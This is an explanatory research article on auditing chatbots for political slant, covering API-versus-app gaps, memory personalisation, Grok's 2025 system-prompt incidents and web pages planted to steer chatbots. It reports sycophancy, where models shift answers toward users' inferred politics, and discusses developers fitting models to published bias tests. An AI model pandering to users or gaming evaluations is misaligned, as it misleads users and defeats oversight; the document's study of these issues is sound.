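A valid score should also stay the same when only the style changes. But the *Post*'s score fell from 80% to 34% after the removal of instructions that never mentioned politics. Experiments in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* suggest that even the instruction not to give the essay a title mattered, perhaps because the word "essay" encourages a model to argue for one side. However, the differences between individual instructions were within the margin of error.

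The *Post*'s reporter may still have labelled the answers correctly, since a 30-word answer leaves out arguments that a longer one would include. But a result for 30-word essays is weak evidence about the answers people usually get. Researchers can test whether a finding holds beyond one format by varying the style instructions in the prompt. Rewriting finished answers in another style, as suggested earlier, tests only the classifier. If a shift between versions appears under only one set of instructions, the new version may be handling those instructions differently.

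## Do tests through an API show what users see?

Tests through an API don't reliably show what an assistant's users see. A newer model can do better than an older one through the API but worse in the chat app. The app adds instructions, memory and tools, and its answers can vary with the person asking. Many of the comparisons described so far used an API, so they measured the model more than the assistant that people use.

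### What the app adds

A researcher who sends a prompt through an API can usually decide everything else the model receives with it. In a chat app, the system prompt and any web search can affect the answer, and so can three other things:

- Memory: Zannettou (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had stored about 80 users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without the user asking, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user.
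- Routing: the provider can send different messages to different models. OpenAI's router moves sensitive conversations to reasoning models, and Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, point out that researchers can't test this at scale through the API.
- Account details: even with memory off, the model often receives the user's full name, approximate location and usage data, according to CITP.

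### A gap that changes between versions

If the API and the app always differed by the same amount, comparisons between versions would still be correct, because the difference would cancel out. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the API score minus the app score for versions A and B. The change that users see is then

$$\Delta_{\text{app}} = \Delta_{\text{API}} - (g_B - g_A)$$

so the API gives the right answer only if the gap is the same for both versions.

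*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared API and app answers from seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The researchers sent the same questions from nine standard tests to the API and the app within seconds of each other, with memory off. The API answers scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 1.3 points higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API but 3.1 points lower in the app. The order reversed because GPT-5.3 scored 2.4 points lower through the API than in the app, while GPT-5.4 scored 2.0 points higher. The test had only 200 questions, so some of that reversal could be chance, but the models' API and app rankings also correlated at only 0.52 on average.

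When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of the apps' system prompts to their API requests, the average size of the gap between API and app results fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date. The providers may also have served slightly different models through the API and the apps.

Kirgis and colleagues tested open conversations, which are closer to everyday use. Another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 each had 14 conversations through the API and 14 in the app, and two research assistants graded every reply. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app. ChatGPT-5 showed more in the app, but the gap was smaller. The API tests therefore exaggerated the improvement between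 the releases, although ChatGPT-4o still showed three times as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-5 in the app.

The API results also changed over time. In August 2025, an earlier benchmark found about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour from ChatGPT-5 through the API. In October, under the same model name, helpful behaviour was far more common. The exact ratios are uncertain because each condition had only 14 conversations and the graders agreed only moderately.

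None of these tests measured political framing, but the same question applies to API tests of politics. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report on a study of nearly 500 races. Researchers used the API to ask GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for and told it to name one candidate and not hedge. It chose the Democrat 97% of the time. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. In the Princeton audit of ChatGPT accounts, only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. However, the Princeton questions didn't forbid hedging, so the difference may be due more to the prompt than to the API.

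### 160 ChatGPT accounts before the midterms

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) ran the audit from 31 October to 3 November 2026. It recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all of which had competitive Senate races. The participants described their politics to the researchers, who did not share this with ChatGPT. The participants then installed a browser extension that sent questions from their own accounts. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news.

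The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each judge received all four answers together, in random order and without labels showing which used memory.

The repeats are essential because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the settings stay the same. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the scores of the two answers with memory, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ the scores of the two without it. The effect of memory is the average gap between answers from different settings, minus the average gap between answers from the same setting:

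$$M = \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{i,j}|P_i - T_j| \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|P_1 - P_2| + |T_1 - T_2|\big)$$

Suppose the answers with memory score +1 and +1, and those without it score 0 and +1. The average gap between answers from different settings is 0.5, and so is the average gap between answers from the same setting, so $M$ is zero and there is no sign of a memory effect. A researcher with only one answer per setting might have drawn the +1 and the 0, and could not have told whether memory caused the difference.

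Across the audit, memory increased the gap by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. This figure measures the size of the gap, not its political direction. By a separate estimate, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The repeats matter less for that estimate, because chance differences in both directions tend to cancel out over many users, but they still make it more precise. If the effect was the same size for both parties' supporters, memory moved the answers they received about 0.2 standard deviations apart.

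Some individual answers differed far more. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer scored 0 without memory and, with memory, an answer scored −3 that recommended the Democratic candidate. An Ohio Republican who cared most about drug costs got answers scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. The audit's two outright recommendations both came with memory on, but that would happen a quarter of the time even if memory made no difference.

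CITP found no substantial differences in tone or sources, and concluded that the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. Answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to the passage Nieman Lab quoted. The conclusion about emphasis is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Labelling the leading frame of each saved answer would test it more directly.

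CITP warns that these results are preliminary and the numbers may change. Participants could also hide parts of an answer before sharing it, and they may have hidden the most personalised parts. ChatGPT could still use people's names and locations when memory was off, so the audit measured the effect of memory, which may be only part of how ChatGPT adapts to its users.

### Answers that depend on the asker

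The effects are much larger when users state their politics outright. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", and rose to 85–93% when the asker was identified as a progressive Democrat instead. The conservative cue moved the answers about eight times as far as the progressive one, partly because the answers already leaned left and had less room to move that way.

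Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. Given no information about that person, the models picked the answer Democrats prefer 75% of the time. When asked to describe the person, they nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. The researchers conclude that standard tests of political bias partly measure how a model adapts to the person it assumes is asking.

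That is probably right, but it doesn't account for the left lean. Describing the asker as an ordinary American or a retiree moved the answers to the right by only about 0.03, compared with 0.47 for the conservative cue. Describing the asker as a student hardly moved them. The researchers accept that the conservative cue probably also works partly as an instruction to answer like a conservative.

Users can also reveal their politics through their choice of words. *Framing the Narrative* tested ten models by swapping terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". This moved the models' stance by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Questions built on opposing premises, such as immigrants straining public services or helping the economy grow, moved it by 1.14 points. Some of the second shift may reflect agreement with the premise rather than a change of position.

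Changing the term reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for seven open-weight models, but only 4.2% for three closed ones. Most of the closed models' reversals came from GPT-6 Luna on multiple-choice questions. In written answers, the closed models reversed only 1.2% of the time. People who use a closed assistant are therefore more likely to see a change in how strongly it supports a side than in which side it supports.

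*AI Pandering* tested whole conversations in which DeepSeek's model played users who argued for their views but never named their ideology. It reports that ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of these conversations. The effect depended on the subject. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in 2020, ChatGPT gave a clear "no" to the most conservative users about 60–70% of the time, compared with more than 85% for centrists and liberals. It said "no" to nearly everyone who asked whether vaccines do more harm than good. The paper treats its estimates as an upper bound because the scripted users expressed their views more clearly than most people do.

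The study then looked for a similar pattern in 7,674 real political conversations from WildChat. It scored the language of users and chatbots from −1 to +1, using 60 pairs of terms such as "estate tax" and "death tax". When a user's score was one point higher, the chatbot's was 0.32 points higher on average. When different conversations by the same user were compared, the figure was 0.42. This is good evidence that chatbots repeat their users' vocabulary, but repeating "death tax" doesn't necessarily mean arguing against the tax. The chatbots also ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old.

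Kelley and Riedl (2026) found that personalisation generally made nine models more emotionally validating and deferential, but had mixed effects on whether they adopted the user's beliefs. Researchers could therefore miss some of the change if they measure only agreement, or mistake politeness for slant if they measure only warmth.

### When the panel and the app disagree

Suppose a provider adds a memory feature and later releases a new model. Here are invented shares of answers about rent control that lead with housing supply, assuming equal numbers of supporters and opponents among the users:

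| | API panel | Users who support rent control | Users who oppose it | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| After the memory feature | 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| After the new model | 40% | 20% | 40% | 30% |

The memory feature changes what both groups read, but the API panel's results stay the same because its prompts carry no memories. The new model then changes the panel's results, but the app's system prompt and memory keep users' answers the same. A researcher who relied on the panel would miss the first change and wrongly report that the new model had changed what users read.

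The average over all users also misses the first change, because the two groups' shifts cancel out. Researchers therefore need to compare versions separately for different kinds of user, as Timoneda did for Grok. A panel can simulate these users by adding the same short biographies or earlier messages to every version's prompts. This method shows how the model adapts to information about the user, but not what information the app would give it.

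### Getting closer to real use

Researchers have four main ways to study answers closer to those that users get.

| Approach | Coverage | Privacy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' accounts | The real app and real memories, but only for people who volunteer | Answers can contain personal details, so participants need to check them | High, because each round needs hundreds of people |
| Scripted users | Any type of user, repeated identically for each version, but with invented histories | No real person's data | Low through an API, but high in the app |
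| Consented logs | Real questions in users' own words, from a self-selected group | People agree to share private conversations, which may still identify them | Low once someone has collected them |
| Developers' own traffic | All users and features | The company processes private conversations, and outsiders usually can't see them | Low for the developer, but outsiders depend on its cooperation |

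Volunteers' accounts give the most realistic answers available to outsiders, but they are poor at detecting small changes over time. If the Princeton estimate of 0.10 standard deviations was only just significant, its standard error was about 0.05. Two audits of that size, one before and one after a memory update, would reliably detect only changes of at least about 0.2 standard deviations, twice the estimated effect. Using the same volunteers both times should help, although the memories stored in their accounts will have changed in between. Other studies of real users have been smaller still, such as *Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis* (2025), which had 38 participants.

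Researchers can give scripted users accounts in the app itself. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) used two political personas and a neutral one to test ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions. The main obstacle is speed. Wang and colleagues asked at most 150 questions every three hours to stay within the providers' limits. At that rate, collecting the earlier panel's 14,000 answers would take nearly 12 days, and the provider could change the service without notice in that time. The terms of service may also restrict automated use.

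Chat logs shared with users' consent are the best public source of realistic prompts, but they are less useful for estimating what typical users see. WildChat's users chose a free website outside the official ChatGPT app, so the chatbot probably had no memory of them. *AI Pandering* searched several hundred thousand conversations and found only 39 users who explicitly called themselves liberal and 3 who called themselves conservative. The questions people ask also change with the news, so a difference between two months of logs may have nothing to do with the model.

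Developers can solve that problem by randomly assigning users to the old or new version and comparing the answers over the same period. They could also break the results down by what the system remembers about each user, without releasing any conversations. But outsiders would have to trust the company's figures, as they do with OpenAI's estimate of bias in its real traffic. An independent auditor given access to the raw data at the company could check the sampling and labels and publish only totals.

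Until outsiders have that access, a reasonable compromise is to run the large panel through the API and repeat a small random part of it in the app for each version. This gives an estimate of $g_B - g_A$, the error in the change measured through the API. Researchers have to collect the old version's app answers before the new version is released, because the provider may remove the old version from the app while keeping it on the API.

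## Could these measures reveal deliberate manipulation?

Repeated tests can show that an assistant's framing has changed, especially if the change is broad and lasts for weeks, but they can't show that anyone intended it. In the best-known cases, which involve Grok, the evidence of intent came from published instructions and public statements rather than from measuring the answers.

People inside a company can change an assistant's framing mainly by editing its system prompt or changing its training. Editing the prompt takes minutes and can affect every user at once. Changing the training takes longer but leaves no line of instructions for anyone to find later. Outsiders can do neither, but they can publish web pages in the hope that an assistant will retrieve them or a developer will collect them as training data. Research has shown that text planted in training data can change how a model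 behaves.

### Grok in May and July 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. One user who asked about baseball player Max Scherzer's salary got an explanation of the claim, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The replies stopped within hours. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt and said the modification had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). The company said the change had bypassed its review process but did not name the person responsible, Neowin reported. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts.

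In early July, xAI instructed Grok in its published prompt not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were substantiated (Fortune, 2025). On 8 July, Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction the same day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

That instruction seemed the obvious cause, but xAI later gave a different explanation. xAI said an update late on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). After experimenting with removing parts of the instructions, xAI blamed three passages, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering,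 and to reply like a human and be engaging. None mentions Jews or Hitler. If xAI's account is right, people wrote these instructions deliberately but did not intend the results.

Users noticed both incidents without a prompt panel because the answers were so strange. A weekly panel would have had about a one in ten chance of falling within the 16 hours of the July incident, and a daily panel about two in three. A panel run through the API could have missed both incidents, since the faulty instructions applied to Grok's replies on X. Panels are more useful for detecting changes that users wouldn't notice, such as answers about rent control that start mentioning housing supply first.

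### Replaying old system prompts

The *New York Times* looked for subtler changes by using the API to run Grok with its past system prompts and ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago (The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). With the prompt from 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" on this subject. With the prompt from 6 July, Grok answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

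By 11 July, the changes to the prompt had shifted Grok's answers to the right, especially on questions about government and the economy. The Decoder reports that Grok still leaned left on social issues, while heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that it had moved further left on them. If it had moved further left, an average over all 41 questions would have understated both shifts. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

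This design identifies a cause much better than an ordinary comparison of two dates, because the reporters changed the prompt themselves. But replaying old prompts can't show what xAI may have changed in the model over the same period. Brookings thinks fine-tuning is the most likely cause of Grok's shift. Its main example is a question about the biggest threat to Western civilisation, which Grok first answered with misinformation and disinformation. Musk called this an "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next day's version answered with low birth rates instead. But a new prompt could just as easily have caused this overnight change.

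That example is close to a change of frame in Entman's sense, because the new answer defines a different problem. It also provides the clearest evidence of intent in any of these cases, in Musk's own words.

With access to both models and both prompts, researchers could separate the two causes by testing all four combinations. Here are invented shares of answers that lead with housing supply:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
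|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 45% |
| New model | 32% | 50% |

The total change is 20 points. The new prompt adds 15 points with the old model and 18 with the new one, so it accounts for most of the change. The new model adds 2 points with the old prompt and 5 with the new one.

### Grok's search in 2026

Deliberate manipulation is harder to detect when an assistant also searches the web, as a test from October 2026 shows. This is the study mentioned earlier, in which GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97% of the time when forced to pick a candidate. The research group Convovo, led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, also tested Grok 4.7. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that the researchers asked each model three times about each of 479 races, with search switched on. Grok refused 375 times. When it picked a major-party candidate, it chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038 answers (92%).

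In a follow-up test, the researchers switched off search and listed the candidates with their parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT. This suggests that Grok's choices depended on what it found online, but the test also changed the information in the question. Extra, hidden instructions may also have influenced Grok's choices. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the researchers noticed them in some of its requests.

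*Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Parikh thinks the models' choice of search terms reveals implicit values, but those values could come from ordinary training. Grok's 92% is no better evidence of a political instruction than GPT's 97%.

### Web pages planted for chatbots

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the "Pravda network" in 33% of their answers. The test used 15 false stories that the network had spread, according to The Decoder. The network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers (Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025)). It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to NewsGuard's report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. Some researchers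 suspect that the network's real audience is chatbots, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised this audit in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They wrote that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts or its coding rules, and that it had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

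They ran their own audit in April 2025, putting 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21, or 5%, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8%, linked to Pravda sites, but only four of them used the links to support disinformation.

The researchers think most of these links came from "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. Of the 34 links, 14 appeared in answers to NewsGuard's very specific prompts and 20 in answers to prompts that Alyukov's team had written to match obscure Pravda stories. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, the links should have appeared across all types of prompt. However, this comparison is limited because only three of the 13 prompts concerned widely debunked claims.

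The two explanations also overlap. Lawfare describes how propagandists can exploit data voids by spreading a story across fringe websites until AI systems pick it up, and Alyukov's team accepts that some voids may be artificial. The audit is therefore good evidence that ordinary users rarely saw Pravda's claims, but weaker evidence about whether anyone had planted them for chatbots to pick up.

Three audits used other kinds of question. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that mainstream news hardly covers. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) studied 18,263 answers from four AI search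 assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election.

| Audit | Questions | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | False stories from the Pravda network | Repeated the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Kremlin-linked claims, most of them obscure | Supported the claim | 5% |
| Demos, from InternetUA | Claims by one sanctioned organisation | Supported or amplified the claim | About 17% |
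| Global Disinformation Index | Topics with little mainstream coverage | Repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites | 70% and 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvian election, in Russian | Cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced | 34.6% |

It is hard to tell from these figures whether the problem grew between 2025 and 2026, because the questions and the things counted differ so much. To measure a trend, researchers would have to repeat one audit with the same prompts and rules.

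The Latvian study fits neither explanation well. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations to hostile-state sources, and most of the others were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The citations appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids can't explain most of them, and they didn't increase before the election. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame how the assistants choose sources in Russian, and they found a similar pattern in Russian-language answers about Sweden's election.

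Most of the answers in the Latvian study were factually sound, so if the sources influenced readers, they probably did so through what the answers emphasised. Counting citations doesn't measure emphasis. Researchers could test for this influence by labelling the leading frame of answers to the same questions in each language, with search on and off. A difference between languages that disappears without search probably comes from the retrieved pages or the way the assistant uses them, while one that remains is more likely to come from the model.

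### Which shifts are easiest to detect?

A shift is easiest to detect when it affects many topics, reaches every user and lasts for weeks, because each prompt adds evidence of the same change and each round of testing is another chance to find it. A manipulator who wanted to avoid detection would therefore have good reason to target a single topic, language or group of users.

Averaging over the whole panel dilutes such a shift, as the earlier calculation for one topic in a hundred showed, so researchers have to check individual topics, languages and groups of users. In the Latvian study, assistants cited hostile-state sources in 34.6% of Russian answers but only 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. An audit in English alone would have seriously underestimated how often Russian answers cited these sources. Timoneda's comparison of two Grok releases showed that results can also differ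 between groups of users.

Testing every combination quickly becomes expensive. With 100 topics, 10 languages and three types of user, there are 3,000 combinations. Under the earlier assumptions and with the Bonferroni correction, detecting a 20-point shift in any one of them would take 39 prompts per combination, or 585,000 answers per version. Generating those answers would cost about $36,000 at the GPT-6.2 Astra price given earlier, not including the cost of labelling them.

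Most groups should choose combinations where someone has a motive to manipulate the assistant, such as topics the owner has complained about in public, issues in an upcoming referendum, or languages in which a foreign government runs propaganda campaigns. Researchers can add a random selection of other combinations that changes monthly, so that a manipulator can't be sure which ones are untested.

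### Why part of the prompt panel should stay private

If researchers publish their whole panel of prompts, a company that wanted to hide a slant could train its assistant to give balanced answers to those prompts and leave its other answers unchanged. Timoneda describes the general problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

It could also happen by accident, if a developer collects the published prompts along with the rest of the web or keeps adjusting a model until its score improves. Brookings similarly says it is unclear whether companies can game OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests of political bias.

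Keeping all the prompts secret also has a drawback, because outsiders can't check them for bias, which was part of the objection to NewsGuard's audit. A reasonable compromise is to write 1,000 prompts, publish a random 500 and keep the rest private. Because the split is random, a new version should shift by about the same amount on both halves. Suppose the old version led with housing supply in half its answers, and the new one does so in 30% of answers to the public prompts but 48% of answers to the private ones. That would be strong evidence that the developer had fitted the model to the public half, deliberately or not. With five answers per prompt and the earlier assumptions, researchers would usually detect a gap of 4.3 percentage points or more.

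However, the provider receives private prompts as soon as researchers send them. Researchers can make the prompts harder to recognise by sending them from several accounts, mixed with ordinary questions. They can also replace some after each comparison and publish the ones they retire. They can publish a cryptographic hash of the private set at the start to prove that they didn't choose convenient prompts afterwards. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it would change if the prompts did.

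### From a change to its cause

Even a well-measured shift does not show which part of the system caused it or whether anyone intended it. Grok 4 illustrates why intent is hard to establish. In July 2025, xAI said that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, the model sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said on the subject. xAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, was that the model inferred from who had made it that it should align itself with the company. xAI then added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis. Someone who had seen only the answers could not have distinguished that inference from a secret order to repeat Musk's views.

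The timing and pattern of a shift can still be evidence for or against intent. A change confined to a subject the owner has just complained about is more suspicious than a small change across fifty subjects, which a new model could easily produce. But this evidence is circumstantial, and companies also fix real errors after complaints.

Published system prompts would help reveal manipulation, because anyone could rerun them as the *New York Times* did. In November 2025, Anthropic and xAI published prompts for their assistants, while OpenAI, Google and Meta published none for their leading systems, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Anthropic also logged changes to its prompts online, but the published text left out descriptions of the model's tools.

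A published prompt is only useful if it matches the one in use. Willison found that one of the lines xAI blamed for the July incident was missing from the history of its published prompts. A researcher who replayed every prompt in that history would not have tested that line. Willison suggested that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live, since its manual process had failed.

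To establish intent, investigators would also need the company's internal change log, showing who made each edit, who approved it and what reason they gave. For the May incident, such a log could have shown who bypassed the review. Messages between employees might show what they expected the change to do.

Most outside researchers can inspect much less. They can test the answers, run models with downloadable weights themselves, and read any prompts a company publishes, along with general rules such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. But Timoneda points out that developers disclose only part of the process that shapes political answers. Alyukov's team wants companies to give auditors more access and to publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots.

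An evaluator with full access could confirm which prompt was live on a given date, then change one component at a time until the shift disappeared. This would usually identify the cause if it lay in the prompt or the search tool. Training would be harder to check, because ordinary training data can shift a model's stance even when the developer has no political aim, as in the earlier experiments on small models. Evaluators would need to read samples of the training data and the instructions given to the people who rated the model's answers, and compare checkpoints from before and after each training stage.
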